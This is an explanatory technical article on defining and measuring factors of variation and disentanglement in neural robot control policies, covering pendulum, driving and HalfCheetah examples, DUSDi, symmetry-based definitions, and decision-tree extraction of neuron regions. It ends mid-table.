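# Defining and measuring factors of variation in learned robot control policies

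## Learned controllers and the idea of separate factors

A robot controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers used to write nearly all controllers by hand, as equations and rules that another engineer could read and check. A learned controller is instead a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from trial and error or from examples. Nobody writes down its rules, so engineers can't look them up when a car swerves or a legged robot falls. Researchers ask whether such a network contains separate skills or strategies, for instance some neurons for steady walking and others for recovering from a slip, and whether a number can express how separate they are. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a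 way to do this for small networks. Its terms come from control engineering, research on images and information theory, and a pendulum is enough to introduce the control engineering terms.

### A pendulum and its policy

In the pendulum task, a motor at a joint has to swing a hanging rod up and hold it upright. The *world state* at any moment consists of the joint's angle and angular velocity. The *observation* is what the network receives from the sensors. Farama, the foundation that maintains the Gymnasium collection of simulated tasks, documents three observed numbers for this pendulum: the cosine of the angle, the sine of the angle and the angular velocity. The *action* is a single torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. A *policy* is the learned function that maps observations to actions. Here, it uses layers of neurons to turn three numbers into one. Each neuron computes one number from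 the numbers it receives, and that number at a given time step is the neuron's response.

For the pendulum, the observation and the world state contain the same information, because the sine and cosine of an angle together determine the angle. If the sensors left out the angular velocity, the same observation of a leaning rod could come from a rod moving up or down. In the driving task that Wang and colleagues also studied, the policy receives images from a front camera, while the world state includes the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, neither of which the network receives directly.

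The policy runs in a *closed loop*, so its actions affect its later observations. If the rod leans a little to one side, the policy turns the observation into a torque, the torque and gravity together change the rod's angle and velocity, and the rod's new state produces the next observation. In symbols, the state sₜ gives an observation oₜ = h(sₜ), the policy gives an action aₜ = π(oₜ), and the next state sₜ₊₁ follows with a probability that depends on sₜ and aₜ. The policy's errors can therefore change its later inputs, whereas a network that sorts photographs can mislabel one without altering the next. If the torque is slightly too weak, the rod leans further, and the policy then receives an input that a better policy might never encounter.

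There are two common ways to produce a policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each time step, and the training procedure searches for weights that increase the total reward. The pendulum's reward in Gymnasium is −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 u²), where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity and u the torque. A rod that stands upright and still with the motor off scores 0, the maximum. A rod that hangs motionless scores −π², about −9.9, at every step. Full torque lowers the score by only 0.004, so the formula only slightly discourages wasted energy. Wang and colleagues trained their pendulum policies with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and changes the weights by a limited amount to make those actions more likely.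 Training stopped when the total reward of an episode reached −500, roughly what a rod hanging still would score over fifty steps, or after a maximum number of iterations.

In *imitation learning*, a network learns from examples supplied by a person or program that can already do the task. A person could balance the rod with a joystick while a computer records each observation and the torque the person chose. Training would then adjust the weights until the network's torques came close to the recorded ones. The driving policy was trained in much this way, on roughly 200,000 pairs of an image and a control command, drawn from real and simulated data. Training reduced the average squared difference between the network's command and the command in the pair. Wang and colleagues call this supervised learning, the broader term for learning from inputs paired with correct outputs.

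### Factors of variation in images

A *factor of variation* is one of the separate things that can differ between cases, and the idea is clearest in pictures. The usual reference is *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), although attempts to separate such factors go back at least to a method that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992. In the review's example, light sources, object shapes and surface materials jointly produce an image. The pixels mix their effects, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object that is not there. The causes are still separate, in that someone can move the lamp without changing the objects. Bengio and colleagues also observe that in natural data, different factors tend to change independently of each other, and only a few tend to change from one moment to the next.

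Factors of variation can be specified exactly in artificial images. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) uses 480,000 computer-drawn scenes, each showing one object in a room. Six factors describe a scene: the object's shape (4 values), its size (8), its orientation (15), and the colours of the object, the floor and the wall (10 each). There is one image for every combination of these values, which gives the total of 480,000. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each), but six numbers are enough to specify it. The experimenter knows those six for every image and can hold five of them fixed while turning the object through its 15 orientations.

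A network that processes such an image computes a shorter list of numbers from it, called a *representation* or code. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which different parts of the representation carry different factors. Kim and Mnih use a strict version, which they credit to Bengio and colleagues, in which a change in one number of the code corresponds to a change in one factor, and that number is relatively unaffected by changes in other factors.

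A small example shows the difference between a separated code and a mixed one. Four images show an object that is either blue or red and either upright or tilted. Let c be 0 for blue and 1 for red, and let a be 0 for upright and 1 for tilted. The separated code for each image is (c, a), and the mixed code is (c + a, c − a).

| Image | Separated code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, upright | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
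| Blue, tilted | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Red, upright | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red, tilted | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The mixed code keeps all the information. Half the sum of its two numbers gives the colour and half their difference gives the tilt, so a later layer of a network could use either code equally well. The mixed code is harder for a person to read one number at a time, because a first number of 1 could mean a tilted blue object or an upright red one, and a change of colour alone changes both numbers. Since both codes work for the network, there is no obvious reason for training to produce the separated one. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring Disentanglement* that Locatello and colleagues came to a similar view in a large comparison, finding that no method can separate a predefined set of factors from unlabelled data without some built-in assumption.

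Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentanglement from *invariance*. An invariant representation ignores some factor. For example, a shape detector that responds identically to red and blue cubes discards their colour. A disentangled representation encodes colour separately from shape. Bengio and colleagues prefer to keep such factors because designers often cannot know in advance which ones a later task will need.

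Kim and Mnih themselves call the strict definition simplistic, because it does not allow for factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy. Carbonneau and colleagues find no definition that everyone accepts, and they illustrate correlation with photographs of fruit, where type and colour are different ideas but the type is a good guide to the colour. When two factors share information, the parts of a code that carry one will also carry some of the other, however well the network is trained. Carbonneau and colleagues also question whether one factor should always occupy one number. An angle written as a single number from 0 to 2π jumps at the end of each full turn, though the object has hardly moved. Writing the angle as a sine and a cosine removes the jump, and the pendulum's observation uses these two inputs for its one physical angle.

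### Entropy and mutual information

Phrases such as "carries a factor" need a measure, and Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* supplied the one in use. Its starting point is *entropy*, the uncertainty of an outcome before anyone has seen it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.081 bit, since its outcome is hardly in doubt, and a coin with two heads has none.

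*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y).

Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong, at random, 1 per cent of the time. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about X before seeing the copy and 0.081 bit after, so the copy carries 0.919 bit about the coin. This is less than 0.99 bit, even though 99 per cent of the copies are right, because, as Shannon points out, the observer does not know which copies are wrong. In his extreme case, a copy that is wrong half the time carries 0 bits, although it still matches the coin in half of all tosses by luck. A copy that is wrong one time in ten carries about 0.53 bit, and a copy that is wrong every time carries the full bit, because the observer only has to reverse it.

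Mutual information is appealing for studying neurons partly because it does not depend on whether a response rises or falls with a factor, or on whether the relation is linear. For example, a neuron in a pendulum controller might respond strongly whenever the rod leans far to either side. Over a symmetric set of angles, its correlation with the angle would be zero, but its mutual information with the angle could be high. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the response gives as much information about the angle as the angle gives about the response. It is zero only if the two are independent.

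If the four images in the table are equally likely, colour and tilt each have an entropy of 1 bit. The first number of the separated code carries 1 bit about colour and 0 about tilt. The first number of the mixed code equals 0 or 2 half the time, which determines the colour, and 1 the other half, which leaves both colours equally likely. It therefore carries 0.5 bit about colour and, by the same reasoning, 0.5 bit about tilt. The second number of the mixed code also carries 0.5 bit about each. Both codes carry 2 bits about the image in total and differ only in how they distribute this information across their numbers. Disentanglement scores that use mutual information are based on this difference.

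### Three senses of "interpretable"

Wang and colleagues extend this idea from pictures to robots, proposing that each neuron should learn an abstraction tied to one strategy for one part of a task. In a walking robot, one neuron might follow the phases of the gait while another tracks recovery from slipping. An engineer could then tell from a single number whether the robot was slipping. If each behaviour is spread across several neurons, as colour and tilt are spread across the numbers of the mixed code, interpreting the neurons one by one is hard even in a small network.

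Whether this would make the controller interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means. Suppose the pendulum policy applies full torque just as the rod passes the top. Interpretability could mean *prediction*, so that a person who knows the current angle and velocity can name the torque before the motor applies it. It could also mean *explanation* of an action already taken, for example that the policy braked because the rod was turning too fast to stop by itself. Wang and colleagues mention both in their introduction. An engineer who wants to repair the policy must also be able to *find and change* the part responsible, so that the braking becomes gentler and the swing-up does not change.

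A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who has watched the rod for an hour may predict very well what its motor will do without knowing anything about the network. An explanation based on fast rotation may be plausible but wrong if the network was actually responding to something else that happened to accompany it. An engineer may find by trial that halving one neuron's output softens the braking without knowing what else the neuron does.

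Separated factors would plausibly help most directly with repair. Adding 1 to the first number of the separated code turns a blue upright object red and leaves it upright, whereas the same change to the mixed code shifts colour and tilt by half a step each. Separated factors would help with prediction and explanation only if a person could also recognise them. A neuron could carry exactly one factor that is a combination of speeds and angles nobody has a name for.

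### No list of skills

All of this assumed a known list of factors. Kim and Mnih could score a code for their drawn scenes because they could generate images with one factor fixed and the rest varying. They also trained networks on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, for which no such list exists. With the photographs, they could only vary one number of the code at a time and look at how the generated face changed, which they considered too subjective for comparing algorithms reliably.

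Factors of variation are even harder to identify for a policy than for images of faces. A person can at least guess that faces differ in hair colour and head direction, whereas a robot's strategies emerge during training and, as Wang and colleagues put it, are unknown beforehand. The training signal does not label these strategies either, since the pendulum's reward is based on angle, speed and torque, and the driving data pair images with commands. Wang and colleagues therefore use decision trees to extract conditions on the world state from the policy's behaviour, and score the neurons against these conditions as substitute factors. Even for the pendulum, the right list of factors is open to dispute. An observer might count two skills, swinging up and balancing, or three, if swinging up from the left and from the right are counted separately, and the reward does not establish which count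 is correct.

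## What could count as a factor of variation in a policy

Any score for separateness compares the neurons with a list of factors, so it depends on whether an observer counts, for example, two pendulum skills or three. Researchers have defined factors in four ways. A factor can be a quantity in the world that the policy represents, a skill variable that someone feeds into the policy, a symmetry of the world, or a region of world states in which one neuron responds the same way.

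### A quantity that the policy represents

The most direct way to carry the idea over from images is to define factors as properties of the world. Let q(s) be any quantity determined by the world state s, such as a car's speed, and let z be the list of neuron responses. Then q is a factor for the policy if the mutual information I(z; q(s)) is greater than zero. The policy separates q from the other quantities on a list if one neuron, or one group of neurons, carries information about q and little about the others.

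Wang and colleagues describe a neuron in one of their driving networks whose response followed only the car's speed among the state variables they had chosen. When they removed the neurons that mostly followed speed, one at a time, the car stayed in its lane about as well as before. A policy can therefore represent a quantity separately even when its performance on the task hardly depends on it.

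The condition I(z; q(s)) > 0 is easy to satisfy. The pendulum network receives the full world state, so its neurons will carry some information about almost any quantity that depends on angle and velocity, including those of no practical interest. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which quantities to list as factors. Angle and angular velocity are the obvious choice for the pendulum, but energy, which depends on both, may be more useful for the swing-up, because a motor too weak to lift the rod directly has to add energy over several swings. A neuron that tracked only energy would count as mixed if the list were angle and velocity, but as cleanly separate if the list began with energy, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either list.

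### A skill variable fed to the policy

A designer can also build the factors into the policy, which then takes a skill variable c as well as the state s. It has the form π(a | s, c), the probability of each action a given both. If c has N components c¹, …, cᴺ and the world state has N parts s¹, …, sᴺ, where the superscripts are labels, not powers, then the skills are separate when changing cⁱ affects only sⁱ. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a car in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. If one skill variable changes speed, steering and headlights together, a learner will struggle to switch on the lights while holding its course. With a separate component for each, it can set all three at once.

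DUSDi extends an earlier method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which trains a policy without any task reward. DIAYN picks a skill at random, runs the policy with that skill, and trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the skill from the states the robot reaches. The policy receives a reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to reach recognisably different states under different skills. This training raises I(S; C), the mutual information between state and skill.

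I(S; C) does not depend on how the skills are labelled. Three components with five values each give 125 skills. If someone shuffled the 125 labels at random, each skill would still lead to its own recognisable states and I(S; C) would be the same, but a change in one component could now alter everything in the world. DUSDi removes this freedom by pairing each component with one part of the state. Its objective is

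J = Σᵢ [ I(Sⁱ; Cⁱ) − λ I(S⁻ⁱ; Cⁱ) ],

where S⁻ⁱ stands for all parts of the state except the i-th. The first term rewards a component for controlling its own part, and the second penalises it for leaving traces elsewhere. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 because some parts of the world cannot move alone. A robot that moves an object with a tool must also move the tool, and a heavy penalty would teach it to leave the object where it is.

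The penalty is mild because λ is 0.1 in every experiment. A component with five equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it fully determines its own part of the state and the other parts reveal nothing about it, it scores 2.32. If the other parts also reveal its value completely, it still scores 2.09.

Computing the two terms exactly is intractable, so DUSDi trains two discriminators for each component cⁱ. One predicts cⁱ from sⁱ, and the other predicts it from the remaining parts of the state. At each time step, the policy's reward is the log probability that the first discriminator assigns to the true value of cⁱ, minus λ times the log probability that the second assigns to it, summed over the components. Each estimate is a lower bound because an imperfect discriminator misses some of the information. A lower bound is safe for the first term, which training should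 raise, but less safe for the penalty, because a weak discriminator makes the traces of cⁱ in the other parts look smaller than they are. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty calls for an upper bound, but they keep the lower one because upper bounds are complex to obtain.

DUSDi also changes the value function, the network that estimates future reward during training. Because the reward is a sum over components, DUSDi learns one value function per component and adds them up. This made little difference in the simplest environment, but in the two more complex ones the discriminators could identify the skills much more accurately than with a single value function for the whole sum.

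All four test environments are simulations. In 2D Gunner, a point moves on a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller moves ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In iGibson, a wheeled robot with an arm moves about a room, looks at objects and switches appliances with a remote control. DMC-Walker is a standard walking robot. Hu and colleagues expected little benefit there because its tasks mainly require moving from place to place.

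The DUSDi paper tested separateness by running the trained policies for 100,000 steps and drawing a new skill every 50 steps. Disentanglement measures the extent to which each skill component affects only one part of the state, completeness measures the extent to which only one component affects each part, and informativeness measures how well the skill predicts the states the robot visits. The paper compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that has the same components but maximises only I(S; C). Each cell gives the result for DUSDi first and this version of DIAYN second, averaged over three training runs.

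| Environment | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | 0.864 / 0.016 | 0.864 / 0.024 | 0.897 / 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | 0.705 / 0.002 | 0.750 / 0.003 | 0.849 / 0.791 |
| iGibson | 0.833 / 0.017 | 0.834 / 0.019 | 0.854 / 0.752 |

The results are close in the last column and very far apart in the other two. DIAYN's skills affected the world almost as predictably as the other method's, but their components were scrambled, as expected from the argument about shuffled labels. Since the DIAYN version lacks both the pairing and the penalty, the comparison cannot show how much the penalty contributes.

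Hu and colleagues then froze each skill policy after 4 million steps of training without reward, and trained a second policy to solve a task by choosing a skill every 50 steps. They compared DUSDi on 13 tasks with DIAYN, three other skill-discovery methods (CIC, CSD and METRA), three methods that reward exploration (ICM, RND and ELDEN), and reinforcement learning from scratch. DUSDi learned faster and reached higher returns on most of the tasks that required controlling several things at once. On DMC-Walker it did about as well as the earlier methods. A plausible explanation for the advantage is that the learner needs fewer trials. A learner choosing among 125 unrelated skills may have to try all of them in a given state. If each skill instead combines three independent components with five values each, five trials can reveal what every value does, because each trial tests one value of each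 component. If the effect of one component depends on another, as the movement of a computer mouse depends on the hand, the learner must try every pair of their values, which takes 25 trials.

DUSDi needs someone to divide the world state into parts, which Hu and colleagues name as a limitation. In Multi-Particle, however, they could also obtain the parts from camera images with a separately trained network that picks out objects. The definition also covers only how the skill variable affects the world, so the policy network could spread every component of that variable over all of its neurons and still meet the definition. The definition cannot be applied to a policy trained without a skill variable, such as the pendulum policy.

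Imitation learning can also produce skill variables. InfoGAIL, which Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2017, learns from demonstrations by experts with different styles, without style labels. The policy receives an extra code as input, and training rewards behaviour from which another network can recover that code. In a driving simulator, the code came to determine whether the car overtook on the left or right. InfoGAIL does not tie its code to any particular part of the environment, so a person has to watch the behaviour to find out what the code controls.

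### A symmetry of the world

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) starts from transformations instead of quantities. Its example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. Each of the three changes is reversible and affects only one aspect of the world.

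These transformations form a *group*, which means that they include one that does nothing, the combination of any two members, and an inverse for each member. The group G of the grid world is a direct product, G = G₁ × G₂ × G₃, so every transformation combines a sideways shift, a vertical shift and a colour change that do not interfere with each other. Let f map world states to a representation Z. For a policy, f consists of the sensors and the network layers up to the neurons under study. The representation is disentangled with respect to the decomposition G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if three conditions hold.

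1. The group acts on Z, so each g in G turns any point z of the representation into another point g·z, consistently with the way the transformations combine.
2. The map f is equivariant: f(g·s) = g·f(s) for every g and every world state s. Transforming the world and then reading the representation gives the same result as reading it first and transforming the representation.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ and leaves all the other parts fixed.

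The parts may have any number of dimensions and need not line up with single neurons. Higgins and colleagues count a two-dimensional "position" part as disentangled from colour whichever way its axes point. The later scores for single neurons are stricter.

The definition also excludes some factors that seem natural. The roll, pitch and yaw of a robot's gripper would be three represented quantities, but they are not three symmetry factors. The order of rotations matters: turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the turns are swapped. Rotations in three dimensions are therefore not a direct product of rotations about three axes, and the representation must keep them in one part.

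Conversely, one group may split in several ways. A cycle of six positions has the same structure as a cycle of two combined with a cycle of three, though few people would describe a row of six squares that way. Some groups can also be split in ways that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues suppose that the world has a "natural" decomposition, which an agent might discover by acting, and they leave how to find it to later work.

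They also define a stricter, linear version, in which each transformation acts on its part of Z as a matrix. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) writes this as one matrix representation ρₖ for each subgroup Gₖ. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) generalises the idea using a classical theorem that every linear action of a compact group breaks down into pieces that cannot be split further.

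A linear disentangled representation can need more dimensions than the number of values that describe the state. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) studied a dot on a plane that wraps around in both directions. Two numbers are enough to give the dot's position, but a linear disentangled representation of it needs four. Suppose a step to the right multiplies one real number by a, and N steps take the dot once around the plane. The number must then return to its starting value, so aᴺ = 1. The only possible real solutions are 1 and −1, so the number can take at most two values. (Their proof mentions only a = 1.) Using two numbers per direction avoids the problem, because a rotation in a plane returns to its starting point after a full turn.

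Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' main result is that learning an equivariant representation requires transitions, which are records of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. Suppose an agent can be red, green or blue, and one action moves it to the next colour. The order is red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. A learner can't tell these worlds apart from still images alone, because both produce the same ones. But the action has different effects in them, so a representation that is equivariant in one is not equivariant in the other. A robot in closed-loop operation constantly produces transitions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also note that some actions, such as eating an item, are not symmetries, because no further action restores the item.

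Wang and colleagues connect the symmetry definition to policies in an appendix that they present as motivation for their scores. They consider the symmetries of the world state too broad, because an object's colour may be a factor of the world and have no bearing on the task. They therefore bring in a simplified decision process. One map, Q, turns each state into a simpler one, and another, A, does the same for actions. If P gives the next state and R the reward, the simplified versions P′ and R′ must satisfy

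P′(Q(s), A(a)) = Q(P(s, a)) and R′(Q(s), A(a)) = R(s, a).

The simplification Q must give the same result whether it is applied before or after a step, and rewards must be the same in the original and simplified tasks. For a car that has to stay in its lane on a long straight road, Q could drop the distance travelled, since neither the car's next position within the lane nor its reward depends on it. Symmetries of the simplified task would be factors of the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot's position and orientation relative to a target, which matter much more for tracking an object than for walking.

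The appendix then treats one time step of the closed loop as a transformation g, so that g·sₜ = sₜ₊₁ for the world and g·zₜ = zₜ₊₁ for the neuron responses. The first condition holds because Wang and colleagues define how g acts on the responses. They derive the second, that the responses change in step with the world, by substitution, assuming that the present responses determine the next ones. They give no argument for the third, that the responses split into independent parts, but their scores estimate how far the neurons of an actual network meet it.

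The first two conditions also rest on assumptions that may not hold for a robot. If two world states produce the same responses now but different ones at the next step, zₜ does not determine zₜ₊₁. The time step must also be reversible to belong to a group. Even if both assumptions hold, a deterministic closed loop supplies only one transformation, advancing by a time step, along with its repetitions and their inverses. If the motion never exactly repeats, these form a group that does not split into smaller independent groups. Finding separate factors requires someone to change one thing while holding the others fixed, which does not happen when a policy runs on its own.

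An experiment by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues shows that the missing condition matters in practice. They trained a network on 15,000 transitions of the moving dot and required each action to act as a matrix on four numbers. When they also forced the matrices to reserve two numbers for the horizontal direction and two for the vertical, the network learned nearly ideal rotations. Without that constraint, it still learned how each action changes the representation but mixed the horizontal and vertical positions, so it satisfied the first two conditions but not the third.

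### A region where a neuron responds alike

Wang and colleagues base their measurements on regions of world states. Each region is a set of states that meet threshold conditions on the state variables, such as "angle above 0 and angular velocity at most 1", and in which a given neuron's response stays nearly constant. The factor is a yes-or-no variable that records whether the current state lies in the region. Wang and colleagues use one decision tree per neuron to find the regions, then pool the regions from all neurons into a single list. In their pendulum policies, the regions for different neurons roughly divided the plane of angle and angular velocity into quadrants.

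This approach needs no skill variable, known group or prior list of strategies, so it works on any trained policy whose neuron activity and world states can be recorded. A person still has to choose the state variables. For driving, Wang and colleagues used six: speed, heading, sideways deviation, lengthwise deviation, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature. They acknowledge that such a set may not be rich enough to describe what a policy has learned.

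The regions can differ considerably from the quantities a policy represents. If a neuron's response rises steadily with speed, there is one factor under the quantity definition, but there may be three under the region definition, for slow, medium and fast. A region also describes only one neuron, not the whole robot. The motor may apply the same torque in two regions, or quite different torques within one region, because other neurons contribute to the action too.

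### Four hard cases

Wang and colleagues mention in passing several robot behaviours that are useful for testing all of these definitions: the phases of a gait, walking and running, moving forward at high and low speed, and recovery from slipping.

**The phase of a gait** is cyclic, so a cosine and a sine describe it better than one number, as they do the pendulum's angle. Suppose a stride has eight equally spaced phases, which gives the phase an entropy of 3 bits. A neuron that responds as the cosine carries only 2.25 of these bits, because most of its values occur at two different phases. A neuron that responds as the sine also carries 2.25 bits, and the two together carry all 3. Since neither neuron represents the phase fully by itself, a score that looks for a single best neuron would find none. The symmetry definition handles this case best. A shift of phase is a member of a cyclic group,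 and under the definition, the representation should have a two-dimensional part for it.

The skill definition fits the phase of the stride less well, because the phase advances by itself while the skill stays constant. DUSDi would not discover the phase anyway, since Hu and colleagues left the robot's own body measurements out of the objective to encourage more meaningful exploration. The region definition divides the stride into pieces. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Wang and colleagues found a neuron whose regions matched the time on the ground, the time in the air, and the moments of lift-off and touchdown. These regions are easy to name, but the list does not record that touchdown follows flight. Each region depends on only one time step, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

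Walking and running exclude each other. If a robot stands, walks and runs for a third of the time each, knowing whether it is running provides 0.25 bit about whether it is walking. As with the type and colour of fruit, training cannot remove this link. Treating both as values of one factor, gait, avoids the problem. A skill component with several values does this, and so does a represented quantity with three levels. The region definition instead makes every region a separate factor, so its list contains related factors, because the regions of one neuron's tree exclude each other by construction. The symmetry definition would need a transformation that turns every walking state into a matching running state and back while keeping speed, direction and everything else the same, and it is not obvious that one is physically possible.

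**Moving forward fast and moving forward slowly** are Wang and colleagues' example of correlated factors. The two can overlap when they come from different neurons. Suppose a robot's speed is spread evenly between 0 and 3 metres per second, and one neuron has a region "faster than 1" while another has a region "slower than 2". Between 1 and 2, the robot is in both. The two regions share 0.25 bit, the same as walking and running above, even though walking and running excluded each other. If a factor is instead a represented quantity, speed is one continuous factor and there is no overlap. A single skill component with five values could likewise stand for five speeds. "Go one metre per second faster" is not a symmetry, because a transformation in a group has to apply everywhere and a robot already at top speed cannot go any faster.

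Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note a similar problem for position: an obstacle breaks the symmetry of movement near it, though the symmetry survives elsewhere.

**Recovery from a slip** is rare, and all four definitions handle it worse than any other case. If slips occupy 1 per cent of the time steps, whether the robot is slipping has an entropy of only 0.081 bit, so no neuron can carry more information than that about it, however important slips are for safety. An engineer could list the foot's sliding speed as a quantity, but recovery is a sequence of actions, not a quantity at one moment. A skill variable drawn at random during training has no particular connection to slips, and a "recover" component would affect the world only during a slip. A slip that ends in a fall is as irreversible as eating an item, so it cannot belong to a group, whose elements must all be reversible.

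Under the region definition, a rare behaviour such as recovering from a slip is hard to count as a factor, because Wang and colleagues required every region to contain at least 10 per cent of the training data. For HalfCheetah, the data came from 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps, so a region needed about 10,000 steps. If one recovery takes 20 steps, the robot would have to slip 500 times in those 100 runs for recovery to fill a region of its own. Wang and colleagues do report a neuron with regions that match an early touchdown and a forward flip, both of which can destabilise the gait. But since each region contains at least a tenth of the data, these regions probably include common postures that sometimes precede a trip, as well as the trips themselves.

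### What data alone cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of recorded data can, in general, decide between the lists. Let u₁, …, u_d be two or more independent factors with a probability density p(u) = p(u₁) · … · p(u_d), and let each image x depend on them. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(u) has exactly the same distribution as u, while almost everywhere each component of f(u) depends on every original factor (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). The same images could therefore have been generated from either u or the mixed factors f(u).

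The intuition comes from a rotation. Draw two independent factors, each following the same bell curve, as the two coordinates of a point. Many such points form a round cloud. A rotation of the cloud by 45 degrees replaces u₁ and u₂ by

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2,

and the cloud looks the same as before. The new factors are again independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes both of the old ones. Any process that makes an image from u can be rewritten as one that makes it from v. A learner that sees only the images cannot know which pair produced them, and a representation that separates one pair mixes the other. For factors that do not follow a bell curve, one can stretch or squeeze the scale of each until it does, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

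The mixed code for the four coloured objects, (c + a, c − a), is also a rotation of this kind, apart from scale and a sign. In that example the data would reveal the mixing, because the first number takes three values while each true factor takes two. The theorem requires factors with a probability density, which excludes two-valued factors like these. It applies to angles, speeds and positions if they are independent, and Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that are not independent.

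*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data do not help, because the theorem holds even with an unlimited number of images. Some supervision can help, as can a built-in assumption that favours one solution and happens to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also tested how much the assumptions in existing methods help by training more than 12,000 models, with six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without the true labels. The theorem does not rule out that real data have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

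The theorem matters little for represented quantities once someone has listed them. A simulator records the true speed at every step, for example, so anyone can check which neurons track it. The theorem does apply when someone has only the neuron responses and tries to infer the quantities from them. It does not help decide whether to list velocity or energy.

DUSDi escapes the theorem because, unlike a passive learner, it is given the division of the state into parts and sets the skill variable itself, so it knows the true value of every component. Hu and colleagues cite the theorem against an earlier skill-learning method that tried to separate the components by regularisation alone. The same objection would apply to a version of InfoGAIL with two continuous, normally distributed codes. A rotated pair of codes would carry just as much information about the behaviour, so nothing in training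 would favour aligning either code with, say, speed or distance to the next car.

Transitions are more informative than still images for applying the symmetry definition because they show how an action changes the world. However, they do not determine how to split the symmetry group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had to impose the split on their matrices, and Higgins and colleagues assume one.

The region definition assumes that single neurons are the right units and that thresholds on the chosen state variables are the right way to describe them. Together, these assumptions give a definite list of factors for any given network, with no freedom to rotate them. But two networks with the same behaviour can have different lists. For example, an engineer could insert a layer that rotates the neurons' responses and another that rotates them back. The robot would move exactly as before, but the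 regions in which each neuron between those layers responds alike would be different, and a decision tree would extract different factors from them.

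## Extracting factors from a trained policy with decision trees

The region definition relies on decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to input variables to reach a prediction. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the same study under another title, describes how to build them.

### From recordings to trees

The procedure starts by running the trained policy 100 times without changing it. Each run lasts up to 100 time steps for the pendulum and the car, and up to 1,000 for HalfCheetah. At each step, the computer records the observation, the world state, the action and the responses of one layer of neurons close to the output. Wang and colleagues kept this layer small, with four neurons for the pendulum, eight for the car and ten for HalfCheetah.

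Each neuron then gets its own regression tree, which predicts the neuron's response from the world state. The fitting algorithm, CART, tries thresholds on every state variable and keeps the split that leaves the responses on each side closest to their own average. Suppose a neuron responded with −0.8 and −0.7 at two steps when the rod was turning anticlockwise, and with 0.5 and 0.6 at two when it was turning clockwise. The best single prediction for all four steps is their average, −0.1, and the squared errors add up to 1.70. A split at a velocity of zero allows two predictions, −0.75 and 0.55, and reduces the total to 0.01. CART then repeats the search on each side of the split. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, predicts the average response of the recorded steps that reach it.

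Wang and colleagues use three settings to keep the trees small. Each path through a tree has at most three tests, so a tree has at most eight leaves. The 10 per cent minimum for a region applies to each leaf, so each must hold at least about 1,000 of the pendulum's recorded steps. Pruning then removes splits that improve the fit too little. No split survives if a neuron's response has little to do with any of the listed state variables, as happened with one of the eight neurons in a driving network.

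The route from the first test (the root) to a leaf is a *decision path*. Each test along it contributes one condition on the world state, and the conditions joined by "and" form a logic program such as

(s¹ ≤ c₁) ∧ (s² > c₂) → predicted response ẑ,

where s¹ and s² are two state variables, c₁ and c₂ are thresholds, and ∧ means "and".

### The five paths of command neuron 3

Wang and colleagues' main pendulum example uses a neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely connected network in which four "command neurons" feed the motor output. The table gives the five paths of command neuron 3. The angle θ is 0 when the rod is upright and ±π when it hangs straight down. The velocity θ̇ is positive for clockwise motion, so a positive angle means the rod is to the right of upright. Angles are in radians and velocities in radians per second.

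| Conditions | In words |
|---|---|
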